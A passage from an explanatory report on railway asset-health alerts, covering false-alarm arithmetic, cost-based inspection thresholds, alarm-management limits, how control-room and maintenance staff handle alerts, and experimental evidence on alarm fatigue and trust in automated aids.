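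If 5% is the share of good bearings that the model wrongly selected, fewer than 1% of its selections would be right on an ordinary fleet with one condemnable bearing in every 1,000. If 5% is the share of selections that were wrong, the figure depends on how many bad bearings the engineers put on the train, so it does not apply to trains in service.

### When a mostly false alert is worth inspecting

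Inspections can be worth the money even when few alerts are true. Suppose a machine has a probability *q* of developing a fault, an inspection costs *C*, and finding the fault would avoid a loss of *L*. Without an inspection, the railway loses *qL* on average. It should therefore inspect when *qL* is greater than *C*, or when *q* is greater than *C*/*L*. If an inspection costs 500 and the avoidable loss is 20,000, the threshold is 2.5%.

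By this rule, the model with a 1% false-positive rate is worth using. Each day, about 104 inspections cost 52,000 and avoid losses of 90,000, even though 96% of the inspections find no fault.

Even if the alerts justify their visits on average, some may not. Suppose 20 of those alerts have high scores and include four of the true ones, while the other 84 include only half a fault between them. The first group has a 20% chance of a fault per machine, which easily justifies the visits. The second has a 0.6% chance, so the railway would spend 42,000 on visits to save 10,000. The threshold should be a 2.5% chance of a fault. To apply it, the railway needs calibrated probabilities, because a health score of 0.6 cannot be compared with 2.5%.

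Costs differ greatly between assets. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (Bouketta, Niar and Ouarnoughi, 2026) suggests that a missed brake fault could cost €100,000 or more, against a few hundred euros for an unnecessary inspection. At €300 an inspection, the threshold would be a 0.3% chance of a fault. The paper recommends judging models by average cost, which is the total cost of true alerts, false alerts, misses and correct silences divided by the number of cases. In the invented network, the 1% model costs 6.2 per machine per day, compared with 10 for never inspecting and 500 for inspecting every machine daily. These figures exclude the cost of repairs.

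The loss should also include only what the inspection would prevent. If crews recognise only half the faults they visit, the avoidable loss falls to 10,000 and the threshold doubles to 5%. Sometimes an inspection prevents no loss at all. Trains' *FRA makes safety recommendations for hotbox detector warnings* describes two trains, in Georgia and Ohio, whose crews stopped after a detector warning and inspected the axles. The crews were then told to continue with the suspect vehicle still in the train, and both trains later derailed. Short lead times also reduce the avoidable loss, since a visit planned for Tuesday night can't prevent a failure on Monday.

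### What the cost rule leaves out

The rule assesses each inspection separately, as if crews were unlimited. If a railway can visit only 30 machines a night, it should choose the 30 with the largest expected savings. The threshold is then the fault probability of the thirtieth machine.

American railroads met this limit with acoustic detectors, which produced so many alerts that acting on all of them would have overwhelmed maintenance capacity and taken bearings out of service too early, according to Walker, Cline and colleagues (2007) in *Acoustic Bearing Detectors and Bearing Failures*. The railroads asked for a way to find the riskiest of the flagged bearings. MxV Rail's later figures show a very high share of confirmed defects, so false alarms may not have been the main problem, since a railway can also have too many true alerts if most of the defects could safely wait.

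Visits also put people near moving trains and live electrical equipment, and a cost of 500 for labour and travel does not include that risk. A planner might reasonably require a higher probability of a fault before sending a crew out between trains than before adding the same job to a night when the line is closed.

The risk of a rare disaster lowers the threshold. If one failure in 1,000 leads to an accident costing 50 million, the average loss per failure rises by 50,000 and the threshold falls from 2.5% to 0.7%. If only one in 10,000 does, the threshold falls to 2%. Accidents are too rare for most railways to know which figure is right, so setting the threshold partly means judging how much risk to accept. False alarms also do harm if they make staff respond more slowly to later alerts.

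The American freight industry lowered its threshold for hot bearings after the derailment at East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023. Trains' *FRA encourages railroads to make better use of hot bearing detector data* reports that trains now have to stop for inspection at a reading above 170°F (77°C), down from 200°F (93°C). The lower limit should catch more failing bearings, but it should also stop more trains whose bearings are healthy.

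Changing the threshold cannot correct a poor measurement. The University of Texas Rio Grande Valley reports that hot-box detectors tend to underestimate bearing temperatures, and that "non-verified" bearing removals, where no fault is found, have risen significantly. Lowering the threshold makes up for some low readings but leads to the removal of more healthy bearings, and raising it does the reverse. Neither change would have caught the damaged bearing reported by the Acoustical Society of America, because its temperature stayed normal. A second kind of sensor might reduce both missed faults and unnecessary removals.

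### How repeated assessments multiply alerts

A false-positive rate means little unless its denominator is stated. On the invented network, a rate of 0.1% per machine per day gives about 10 false alerts a day. If the model scores every movement and each machine moves 20 times a day, a rate of 0.1% per movement gives about 200 false alerts a day. Five models for five kinds of fault, each with a rate of 0.1% per machine per day, give up to 50.

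Small false-alert rates also add up over time. With a daily rate of 0.1%, a healthy machine has a 31% chance of at least one false alert in a year (1 − 0.999³⁶⁵). This assumes that errors on different days are independent, which they often are not. A harmless but unusual motor may produce an alert every day, so that the false alerts come from fewer machines, with many from each.

If Alstom's metro trial covered all 28 machines for the full 121 days, the model's 178 detections amount to one alert per machine every 19 days. At that rate, a network of 10,000 similar machines would have about 525 alerts a day, even without false alarms, since experts confirmed all the detections. But each detection was of a single movement, and one stone in the track could have caused many of them.

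### Grouping, persistence and trends

The simplest remedy is to group alerts that probably have the same cause. Twelve odd movements by one machine can become one alert, and so can simultaneous alerts from four machines on the same power supply. Staff then have fewer messages to read, but they can miss a second fault if its alerts are grouped with those from the first.

A persistence rule raises an alert only if the condition lasts or returns. The table shows the results of two such rules for the model with a 1% daily false-positive rate, assuming that each fault has been present for at least three days and that errors on different days are independent.

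| Condition for an alert | Faults caught | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive today | 90% | about 100 | 4% |
| Positive today and yesterday | 81% | about 1 | 80% |
| Positive on at least two of the last three days | 97% | about 3 | 62% |

The improvement is probably too large to expect in practice. Suppose 50 of the 100 daily false alerts always come from the same unusual but healthy machines. The two-day rule would remove nearly all of the others but keep those 50, and only about 7% of alerts would be true. Both persistence rules also delay the first alert by at least a day, so a fault that stops the machine within hours of its first sign will never trigger one.

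Trend rules compare an asset with its own past. Cummings and Tournay (2003), in *Sophisticated Alarming Potential of Hot Box Detectors*, explain that this suits bearings because they behave consistently for a long time, then change as wear or fatigue sets in, and the change can accelerate until they fail. Suppose a bearing that normally runs at 40°C reads 45, 53 and 64°C at successive detectors. All three readings are below a fixed limit of 77°C, but a rule triggered by a rise of more than 10 degrees between detectors would produce an alert at the third. Heavy braking could cause the same rise in a healthy bearing, and a bearing that fails suddenly may never show a trend.

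The best field evidence for trend rules comes from Canadian National, a freight railway whose staff began tracking warm bearings from one detector to the next in April 1997. MxV Rail (2002) reports that hot-bearing alarms and burned-off journals (axle ends that break after a bearing overheats) have both fallen significantly since then, per 2.5 million axles scanned. When workshops dismantled the suspect bearings, many had internal defects. Raising the threshold alone would reduce alarms but should lead to more burned-off journals, so a fall in both suggests that the tracking helped. However, this is a before-and-after comparison, and better bearings or other changes could have contributed.

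A trend rule works only if the railway knows that successive readings belong to the same asset. Canadian National planned a system to follow cars between the trackside readers that identify them. Track inspection has a similar problem. Namoano, Starr and colleagues report in *False alarm reduction in railway track quality inspections using machine learning* that imprecise locations make trends harder to detect. They also report that readings above a limit trigger maintenance automatically, even though measurement errors and failed sensors can cause false positives.

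After several derailments that preliminary investigations linked to burnt bearings, FRA advised railroads to re-examine their thresholds and consider using real-time trends to decide when to inspect. *Trains* reports that FRA also stressed the need for enough staff to monitor the data and respond.

### How many alerts can one person handle?

The best-known limits come from oil, chemical and other process plants. In the late 1990s, engineers in those industries came to accept that alarm systems had to fit what people can handle, according to SINTEF's *Rapport om ansvar, kompetanse og vedlikehold av alarmhåndteringssystemer i kontrollrom*, a Norwegian study of control rooms. One result was EEMUA 191, a guide that the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association first published in 1999 and updated in a fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024). In *Operator Response within Instrumented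 Safety Functions*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive recognises a related standard, BS EN 62682, as good practice for process industries.

According to Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers*, these publications put the most that an operator can manage at a long-term average of 12 new alarms an hour. Emerson, which sells control systems, explains that such targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped to write the guidance. They are therefore sensible starting points rather than measured limits of human attention. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Lead process safety metrics* gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, which ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

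These limits don't suit health forecasts well. The invented network's 104 alerts a day average just over four an hour, which is well within the guidance, but they could mean 104 site visits. If the model runs once a night and delivers them all together, they count as a flood, although nobody has to act on them within ten minutes. The guidance is more useful for a control room that receives alarms all day. For forecasts, a railway would do better to compare the number of alerts in each batch with the number it can investigate properly before the next one arrives.

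Even in process plants, the number of alerts is only one concern. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* tells companies to consider other factors too, and includes a method for checking whether high-priority alarms help operators understand what is happening. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2013) has appendices on the logical processing of alarms and on repeating and fleeting alarms, which grouping and persistence rules address.

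### What railways have counted in service

The term "false-alarm rate" is ambiguous because field figures often use different denominators. Amsted Rail's figure of nearly 40% with no defect, for example, is a share of the bearings that railways removed after hot-box alerts. If the detectors had scanned a million healthy bearings (an invented total) for every 40 that railways removed without finding a defect, the false-positive rate, as a share of healthy bearings scanned, would be 0.004%. A supplier could quote either figure for the same detector, so a planner needs to know which one it is.

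Alstom's trial is unusual in reporting both the number of alerts and the number of movements. It had no false alerts in roughly 58,000 movements, but the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.005% per movement, at 95% confidence. The machines averaged about 17 movements a day, so a network of 10,000 machines could still have about nine false alerts a day.

False alarms are a worse problem outside railways. In *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues (2025) interviewed analysts at two Swedish process companies and an equipment supplier. They report that monitoring systems there catch most faults, but that people consider fewer than 20% of alarms informative. The analysts particularly wanted fewer false alarms from broken cables and sensors. The 20% figure is a general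 judgement about such systems rather than a count of alarms, and it is not direct evidence about railways.

### What benchmark scores leave out

A planner choosing a model would want to know how many alerts it gives per asset per day, how many separate failures it catches, and how early it catches them. Researchers seldom seem to measure models this way. Bouketta and colleagues reviewed 68 studies of deep learning for finding railway anomalies and found that accuracy was the most commonly reported measure, used in 42 of them. On the invented network, a model that never gave an alert would be 99.95% accurate, which is more accurate than the model with a 1% false-positive rate.

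Thirty-eight studies reported precision or recall (another name for sensitivity). Only five reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how the share of alerts that are true changes as a lower threshold catches more faults. Bouketta and colleagues prefer this measure for rare faults, but it also depends on the share of faults in the test data and is too high if faults are overrepresented. Two studies accounted for the different costs of misses and false alarms.

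The survey's list of measures does not include alerts per asset per day, results per failure or lead time, though some studies may still report them. Bouketta and colleagues mention one model that predicted equipment failures hours ahead and another that cut inspection work by over 99.7% on five Chinese high-speed lines. The second figure is close to a measure of alert load, but the reduction is useful only if the remaining 0.3% contains the faults. Bouketta and colleagues do not count how many accuracy scores came from balanced data, so their survey cannot show how common that flaw is. They do warn that models tested in laboratories or simulations often perform worse in service. Fewer than a third of the 32 datasets they found are fully public, which makes it hard for others to recalculate the results.

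The Porto metro study shows the difference between counting readings and counting failures. García-Méndez and colleagues present their F-measure of over 98% as a balance between finding real faults and avoiding false alarms. Their best model, with 99.62% accuracy, still misclassified about 2,300 readings. If these were all false positives, staff might receive a single false alert if the errors came in one unbroken run, or more than 2,000 if they were scattered. The data also contain only three failures, so even a model that caught them all could have a true detection rate as low as 37%, at 95% confidence.

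Bouketta and colleagues recommend a minimum set of measures for future studies, which includes the miss rate and, where possible, a cost-sensitive score, but not alert load or lead time. With invented figures, a more useful result might read: "In 300 machine-years of service, the model gave 420 alerts after grouping. Sixty were true and covered 60 of the 75 failures, half of them at least nine days ahead." From this, a planner can expect 1.4 alerts per machine a year, one true alert in seven, and one failure in five without warning.

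## What do railway control-room and maintenance staff do when an alert arrives?

Staff judge whether an alert is real by comparing it with other things they know, such as who is working nearby and what the same machine did last month. Knowing that one alert in seven is true isn't enough to judge the one on the screen. The evidence on how staff make these comparisons comes from one observation study and two sets of interviews, all in Britain, and covers fixed-threshold alarms, reported faults and inspection data. Researchers did not observe anyone acting on a machine-learning health forecast in any of the three studies.

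### Eighteen hours in an electrical control room

Dadashi, Wilson and colleagues studied a London control room that supplies power to urban and suburban lines in *Alarm handling for health monitoring* (2016). Six operators, half of the room's staff, took part. The researchers recorded 22 alarm episodes over two day shifts and two night shifts of 4.5 hours each. Eleven were expected, meaning the operator knew maintenance or testing would cause them, and eleven were unexpected.

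In this control room, an "alarm" is any event that the system announces, including planned tests and events that need no prompt response. Dadashi's thesis reports 1,884 alarms in one week, or about 11 an hour, of which as few as two or three an hour needed immediate action. In a major power failure, the rate can reach 200 an hour. The study's 22 episodes averaged just over one an hour, so they show little about how operators cope with many alarms at once. They do show operators handling alarms during other work, such as planning when to switch off the power for track crews. The operators named this overlap as their main difficulty.

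When an alarm sounded, the researcher started a video camera and filled in a checklist divided into 15-second frames. For each frame, the researcher recorded whether the operator was using the telephone, paper or a particular part of the display, or talking to a colleague. Afterwards, the operator explained what he had done and chose the strategies he had used from a list of 12. For unexpected alarms, he also said whether he had received too much or too little information.

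### One alarm, step by step

Dadashi and colleagues divide alarm handling into four stages: notification, acceptance, analysis and clearance. One unexpected alarm went through all four in about 30 seconds.

Notification is the moment when the operator notices the alarm. A siren sounds, and the name of the site appears on a banner that has room for seven alarms. In this case, the operator looked at the banner and clicked on it within three seconds. He already knew the alarm's category and priority from the colour.

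In the acceptance stage, the operator decides whether the alarm is genuine. In one case, while the operator waited another four seconds for the site's page to load, he glanced at two other screens for the alternating-current and direct-current supplies. No circuit breaker had opened on either supply, so he had ruled out two likely causes before the page appeared.

Staff analyse an alert to find its cause. In one case, the page showed that a charge reading had dropped below its threshold and then recovered. The staff member checked another site, saw that its reading was low too, and took this as confirmation of his diagnosis.

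In the clearance stage, the operator chooses a response and starts it. In this case, he changed a setting on the screen and made sure the area was safe. An alarm can count as cleared before anyone has repaired the fault, as long as there is a plan. In other cases, the plan might be to send technicians and tell the signaller when to expect the power back.

In a longer episode, which took 135 seconds, the operator had to follow three possible routes to find the affected circuit breaker. He then had to close several breakers one at a time because the software did not let him close them together. Some of his response time was therefore due to the software rather than his judgement.

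Dadashi reports that operators accept alarms almost immediately, which also silences the siren, and that they accept alarms from their own tests. In principle, they should accept an alarm only after deciding that the fault is real. If engineers used accepted alarms as training labels for real faults, the model would learn to treat tests as faults.

### How operators fill the gaps

Operators often have to act on incomplete or confusing information, and Dadashi and colleagues list five strategies for doing so, including filtering, queuing and similarity matching. Filtering means ignoring some information, for example by looking only at an alarm's colour and location. Queuing means dealing first with the alarms that most affect safety or delays and leaving others for later. Similarity matching means treating a new alarm like a past one that it resembles.

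In extrapolation, the operator goes further and fills in missing facts until the case resembles one he knows. An operator's account of a power loss illustrates this. The control room receives no signal when the grid supply trips, but the operator can infer that it has tripped when all the voltages it feeds read zero. He then phones the grid company to check.

The fifth strategy is trial and error. The published list defines this as choosing without any system, but these operators tried remedies that had worked in similar cases.

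The evidence is better for some strategies than for others. Dadashi reports in one part of the thesis that queuing appeared in most episodes, but in another that queuing and trial and error appeared in only one. The operators chose strategies from a prepared list, so the method was unlikely to reveal any others. In the last two sessions, the researcher inferred the strategies from recordings and comments.

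Similarity matching and extrapolation both depend on experience, and both go wrong when the new case differs from the old one in a way the operator has not noticed. Because staff get so little feedback on forecasts, a mistaken comparison could go uncorrected for years.

### When planned work hides a real fault

Maintenance work sets off alarms. Operators know the work schedule, so they usually don't consult other sources when an alarm comes from an area where a crew is working. They go almost directly from noticing the alarm to clearing it. In one observed episode, several alarms arrived at once from a test the operator had set up himself. He recognised them, accepted them and logged the event.

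This shortcut can hide a real fault. Suppose a feeder fails near a substation where a crew is testing circuit breakers. The new alarm comes from the same area and at the same time as the test alarms, so operators may attribute it to the crew's work too. Operators told Dadashi and colleagues that unexpected alarms had been attributed to engineering work in this way, and that major problems would have followed if nobody had noticed promptly. These accounts are recollections, and the researchers did not report how often this happened.

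In a hypothetical case, overnight work causes 49 alarms and a real fault causes one. An operator who treats all 50 as expected will be right 98% of the time but miss the only fault. A nearby crew makes a harmless explanation more likely, but does not establish what caused any particular alarm. A better check is to ask the crew whether they have just operated the breaker in question.

Health forecasts would have the same problem. A crew adjusting a point machine can produce strange power curves, which a model may take for deterioration. In the Sydney points study, engineers could later remove from the records failures that workers had caused during tests, but a technician looking at a live forecast needs to know about the work at the time. The technician could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a true forecast because a crew was there the day before.

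### What the checklist results support

The published averages and test results imply the following counts of 15-second frames. The last two rows group the unexpected alarms by what operators said about the amount of information.

| Type of alarm | Episodes | Frames | On the telephone | Using the display area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 11 | 27 | 16 (59%) | 6 (22%) |
| Unexpected | 11 | 61 | 8 (13%) | 32 (52%) |
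| Unexpected, too much information | 6 | 42 | – | 16 (38%) |
| Unexpected, too little information | 5 | 19 | – | 16 (84%) |

Dadashi and colleagues suggest that operators talk to the maintenance team during expected alarms. During unexpected ones, they suggest, operators look for a cause in the display area, the part of the main screen where they open pages about a site. They report statistically significant differences between the two kinds of alarm in the use of both the telephone (*t* = 5.0) and the display area (*t* = 2.7).

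Those tests make the evidence look stronger than it is. Comparing 11 episodes with 11 others gives 20 degrees of freedom, but the paper reports 86, so the tests treated 88 frames as independent observations. The frames were not independent, because a one-minute phone call fills four frames in a row.

A rough correction divides *t* by the square root of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the average number of frames per episode, here four, and *r* is the correlation between frames from the same episode. In the worst case, *r* is 1 and both *t* values halve, to 2.5 for the telephone result and 1.4 for the display result. The usual cut-off with 20 degrees of freedom is about 2.1, so the telephone result probably holds, but the display result falls below the cut-off once *r* exceeds about 0.23. Even the telephone result may partly reflect the time of day, because nearly all expected alarms happen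 at night, when crews are on the track.

Unexpected alarms took longer, but the sources differ on how much. The paper gives an average of 78 seconds for unexpected alarms and 42 for expected ones. But the 11 durations it lists for expected alarms average only 23 seconds, and the 42-second figure seems to come from dividing their total by 6 instead of 11. The thesis gives different totals, which work out to averages of 84 and 47 seconds. Unexpected alarms therefore took between 1.8 and 3.5 times as long.

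The paper also contradicts itself about how the amount of information affected use of the display area. Its results section says operators used the area more when they had too much information, but its discussion says they used it almost twice as much when they had too little. The averages support the discussion only when use is measured as a share of the time. In seconds per alarm, the two groups were close, at about 40 with too much information and 48 with too little.

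Alarms with too much information took an average of 105 seconds to handle, compared with 57 seconds for those with too little. Dadashi and colleagues suggest that operators may be better at finding missing facts than at sorting through surplus ones, or that the system sorts information badly. But operators judged the amount of information after handling the alarm, so a long, complicated case may have left them feeling there was too much. Alarms with too little information include what the operators call ghost alarms, for which no display shows a cause, so there may be little to investigate.

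The two groups contain only five and six alarms, so a single case can strongly affect the result. The 135-second episode accounts for almost half the total time in the group with too little information. The finding is a reasonable hypothesis, which Dadashi later tested in a laboratory experiment with students.

### Fault finding in three maintenance control centres

Electrical control operators respond within seconds, but maintenance technicians can often leave a fault in the log and look at it later. The technicians' work is therefore more like responding to health forecasts. Dadashi interviewed two technicians at each of the centres in the West Midlands, south Manchester and York. They had worked on the railway for an average of 22 years.

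Technicians often left their desks to visit the track, so the researcher could not record them handling faults live. Instead, the technicians recalled recent difficult faults and answered questions about how they had noticed each one, which information had mattered most and how certain they had been. The faults, 25 according to the text of the thesis but 26 in its table, included failed points, lost power supplies, flood warnings and false alarms.

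In 20 of the 25 cases, technicians went directly from noticing the fault to diagnosing it. In the other five, they were unsure whether the fault was genuine and tested that first. The technicians picked the cases themselves and picked hard ones, so one in five can't be taken as the rate at which they check alerts in general.

The technicians got much of their useful information from other people. One knew that engineers were working at Manchester Piccadilly and had heard about a power shutdown there, so he used the diagnostic tools to confirm what he suspected. Another sat in the same room as the signallers, who told him that a set of points might no longer be reporting its position. He checked the points on his own system and, since the day was icy, concluded that the weather had caused the problem. A third rang other signallers and learned that everything was normal towards Manchester but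 not towards Crewe.

Some facts could support opposite conclusions. In one case, the alarm came from a replacement module that engineers had just installed. The installation might have caused a harmless disturbance, or the module might have been faulty.

Technicians also judged alerts by how often the same thing had happened before, a strategy that did not appear in the electrical control room. One said that a certain fault at a certain location came up all the time and was always false. His impression, not based on a count, was that 90% of what the fault systems showed was false alarms. He still expected to have to send a team to check the equipment, but Dadashi reports that technicians ignored some faults because of their history.

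Sometimes an alert correctly shows that something has happened, but staff can find the cause only by visiting the site. The manager of Network Rail's project told Dadashi about a signalling power supply in Essex whose resistance suddenly dropped below the alarm limit. The operator in London sent a team to the track, and they found that a rat had bitten into the supply and electrocuted itself.

### How maintenance experts make sense of asset data

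Managers and planners do similar cross-checking over days or months. For *Identifying Rail Asset Maintenance Processes*, Kefalidou, Golightly and Sharples interviewed ten maintenance professionals for about an hour each, as part of a project to design predictive maintenance for an urban metro. Eight had previously worked in frontline maintenance or engineering. The researchers asked them to recall important incidents and drew up a timeline of each with them.

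Some timelines covered a single repair, such as fixing a recurring drainage problem, and lasted hours or days. Others covered a whole line or type of asset, such as checking equipment before the London 2012 Olympics. In both, people combined their own experience with documents and advice from colleagues. The researchers call this sensemaking, which means building a plausible explanation from new information and existing knowledge.

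One interviewee explained that a contractor inspects the metro's rails with ultrasound and gives each defect a code. The number in the code sets the immediate action: 1 generally means a speed restriction, 2 a clamp and 3 no action. The letters after it set the follow-up, such as removing the defect within seven days. Staff can see from the code what to do and by when, which they can't from the word "deteriorating" on a screen. They still don't accept the codes automatically. Another interviewee said that the codes are generally correct, but that sometimes a detail "doesn't quite tie up" and someone has to check.

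Staff cannot always confirm or rule out a fault by checking. A maintenance manager said that looking at the rail after a defect report rarely adds much, because internal cracks are invisible from outside. Another interviewee had received equipment logs from an outside company in an undocumented format, which the team could not interpret without further work. More data would not have helped in either case.

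The clearest example of judgement came during a temporary repair. Staff clamped a rail defect, imposed a speed restriction and moved a nearby chair, the metal support that holds the rail. They put in wedges to replace the missing support. A maintenance planner was not confident that the wedges would stay in place all day, so he arranged extra inspections. A model given only the entries "clamped" and "speed restricted" would have had no information about the wedges.

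Kefalidou and colleagues explain these decisions with an adapted recognition-primed decision model, in which experts recognise a familiar pattern, think of a response, imagine how it would work out and then act. The interviews offer only limited support for the model, since the researchers used its categories to code them. Their finding that staff go back and forth between data and explanations is more useful, because it qualifies Dadashi's scheme, in which data turn into intelligence one level at a time. An expert may form an explanation early, notice that two reports conflict, and go back to ask for more data.

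These interviews have the same weakness as the control-centre study. People recall incidents selectively and tend to describe their reasoning as tidier than it was. The employer also suggested who to interview. The examples show what experienced staff can contribute, but not how often they do so or how often they are wrong.

### What staff know that a model may lack

Across the three studies, staff drew on several kinds of local knowledge. The last column of the table is an inference, because none of the studies compared staff with a model.

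| What staff know | How they use it | What could go wrong if a model lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby work | To ask whether a crew caused the alert | The model treats a test as deterioration |
| Past faults at the location | To recognise a recurring problem | The model treats each recurrence as new |
| Access to the track | To decide when a team can safely reach the asset | The system recommends a visit that nobody can make |
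| Where crews are | To send the nearest suitable team | The system ranks jobs without considering travel |
| Traffic | To weigh a repair now against one after the peak | A quiet siding gets the same priority as a busy junction |

A railway could supply much of this automatically from its existing timetables, work schedules and crew rosters. But in the centres Dadashi visited, the fault systems did not show engineering work in progress, so technicians had to know about it themselves. Other knowledge, such as a remark overheard from a signaller or a planner's doubts about a wedge, is harder to put into a database.

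Dadashi expects staff in a central office to know less about each location and therefore to depend more on the system. There is some support for this from the York centre, which covers the route from London to Scotland. Technicians there trusted their alerts more than technicians in the two local centres did. The local technicians relied on their knowledge of the location and the asset's history to judge whether a fault was genuine. But York also had more and better-maintained monitoring equipment and more recently updated thresholds, so its technicians may have trusted the alerts more because the alerts were better.

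## How do frequent false alarms change the way staff respond?

The maintenance technicians Dadashi interviewed ignored some faults because of those faults' history. That can be good judgement, but it can also be a sign of alarm fatigue, in which people respond to alerts more slowly, more weakly or not at all after many earlier ones were false or needed no action.

Most of the evidence on how frequent false alarms affect staff responses comes from laboratory experiments, many of them with students. The main railway evidence comes from the investigation of a fatal collision in Washington in 2009, where the control centre received thousands of fault alarms a week. None of this work involved machine-learning forecasts.

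### Disbelief, matching, overload and interruption

Several processes can cause alarm fatigue, and they need different remedies. The best known is learned disbelief, or the "cry wolf" effect. Each false alarm makes people think the next alarm is less likely to be true, so they respond later or not at all. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, who published a book on the effect in 1984, found that people feared a threat less after an earlier one had come to nothing.

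People may also match their response rate to the share of alerts that are true, which is called probability matching. For example, if one alert in five is true, they respond to about one in five. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton reported in 1995 that about nine in ten of their participants did roughly this, while the rest tended to respond to all alarms or none.

Matching is costly when the alerts look alike. If 20 of 100 alerts are true and a planner responds to 20 at random, the planner will catch four faults and miss 16 on average. By the cost rule for inspections, a visit gains *qL* − *C* on average, the expected saving minus the cost. Responding to a share *r* of the alerts gains *r*(*qL* − *C*) per alert, so it is best to respond to all of them if *qL* − *C* is positive and to none if it is negative. With a visit costing 500 and an avoidable loss of 20,000, responding to all 100 alerts gains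 350,000, compared with 70,000 for matching.

Overloaded staff may believe every alert but not have time to investigate them all. Even when they have time, each alert interrupts another job, and the London electrical controllers named these interruptions as their main difficulty. Someone who wants to get back to the interrupted job may silence an alarm before thinking about it.

A railway could find out whether overload or disbelief matters more by changing the number of alerts and the share that are true separately. Halving the number of alerts while keeping the same share true should help overloaded staff but do little about disbelief. Raising the share that are true without reducing the number of alerts should reduce disbelief but do little about overload.

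### When ignoring an alert is sensible

Staff who leave an alert until last may have judged it correctly. A planner who puts off the alerts least likely to justify a visit, but sends crews promptly to the others, is setting priorities. If the planner also becomes slow to act on the alerts most likely to justify one, that looks more like fatigue. Comparing response times across forecast probabilities would help to tell the two apart, provided the probabilities are calibrated.

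A sensible priority can also become outdated. A machine's alerts may have had the same harmless cause for a year, so staff are right to ignore them. If a dangerous fault then produces the same alert, their experience will mislead them. In Washington, equipment that had been giving harmless false readings for 18 months also developed a dangerous fault.

### Thirty-two students and a faulty aid

Many experiments on false alarms use Meyer's distinction (2001, 2004) between compliance, which is acting when the system gives an alert, and reliance, which is taking no action because it gives none. In principle, compliance should depend on how often alerts are correct, and reliance on how often the absence of an alert is correct. False alarms should therefore reduce compliance without affecting reliance.

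In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eyes of people flying a simulated drone with an aid that monitored the drone's systems for faults. When the aid gave many false alarms, pilots looked more at the system gauges and less at their other tasks. They would be expected to do this only if they thought the aid would miss faults. The experiment was too small to establish whether false alarms have this effect.

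*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) describes a more sensitive test with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge below it. Students had to press a key if the gauge's value was outside a safe range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. The gauge went out of range in half of the 80 trials, which lasted 30 seconds each.

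Dixon and colleagues gave one group of students no aid. The other groups heard a spoken alert when their aid detected a failure, and the researchers told students with a faulty aid whether to expect false alarms or misses. The table reports sensitivity as *d*′, which measures how well people distinguish failures from normal readings. A *d*′ of 0 means they were guessing.

| Aid | Alerts in 80 trials | Sensitivity (*d*′) | Average time to respond to a failure |
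|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Always right | 40 | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| 32 false alarms, no misses | 72 | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
| 32 misses, no false alarms | 8 | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid did worse than those with no aid. Their sensitivity was about 1.6 standard deviations lower than that of the group whose aid missed failures, and their responses were about 1.4 standard deviations slower. These effects are very large, but each group had only seven or eight people, so the true sizes could be quite different.

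The false alarms also seemed to reduce reliance. Dixon and colleagues measured tracking in the first seconds of each trial, before any failure or alert. The group with false alarms did not need to watch the gauge then, because their aid never missed a failure. Yet their average tracking error was 243, compared with about 100 to 130 for the groups with a perfect aid or none. The group whose aid missed failures had an error of 182. The difference between the two groups with faulty aids was not statistically significant, but a difference of that size would usually go undetected in groups this small.

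In this experiment, students whose aid gave false alarms still agreed with 93% of true alerts, compared with 96% in the group whose aid was always right, so they dismissed very few real failures. They mostly responded late, probably because they checked the gauge first. The usual summary, that the students learned to disbelieve the aid, is therefore too simple.

Their low sensitivity came mainly from believing false alarms. They agreed with 35% of the false alarms, and overall they reported a failure in about 30% of the trials that had none, compared with 7% with the perfect aid. If maintenance staff behaved the same way, a railway would notice slower decisions and wasted visits before it noticed ignored faults.

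The same figures can be used to test for probability matching. In this group, 40 of the 72 alerts (56%) were true. Students who matched that rate without looking at the gauge would have accepted about 56% of both true and false alerts, but the students actually accepted 93% of the true alerts and 35% of the false ones. People therefore do better than matching when they can check the evidence. A technician who can replay a point machine's power curve has some chance of doing this, unlike one who sees only a score.

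### Do false alarms damage trust more than misses?

Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms harmed overall performance more than misses did. They did not measure trust, and they suggest several reasons for the result other than false alarms being inherently worse. The group with false alarms heard 72 alerts, while the group with misses heard eight, so some of the harm may have come from the number of interruptions. False alarms are also easier to notice. Someone who hears an alert and sees a normal gauge knows at once that the aid was wrong, whereas a miss may go unnoticed until the trial ends.

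The newest direct test, *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026), removed that difference by making false alarms and misses equally noticeable. Its 68 participants monitored drones with the help of a collision-avoidance aid. Both kinds of error lowered trust by a similar amount. Participants complied more with the aid that missed collisions and relied more on the one that gave false alarms, as Meyer's distinction predicts.

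This is good evidence against a general rule that false alarms damage trust more. It does not rule out the spillover that Dixon and colleagues found, because people could still rely less on an aid with many false alarms than on a perfect one. On a railway, however, false alarms are usually easier to notice than missed faults. A crew that finds a healthy machine knows that night that the trip was wasted, while a missed fault may become apparent only when the machine fails. False alarms may do more damage to trust in practice because staff see more of them.

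Trust may also be less important than it seems. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025), low trust went together with good use of the alarms. The researchers tested 112 professional airport screeners and analysed the results of 99. An aid marked possible explosives on X-ray images of bags, and 48 of its 80 alarms were correct. By contrast, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), a doctoral dissertation, argues that false alarms reduce compliance by reducing trust.

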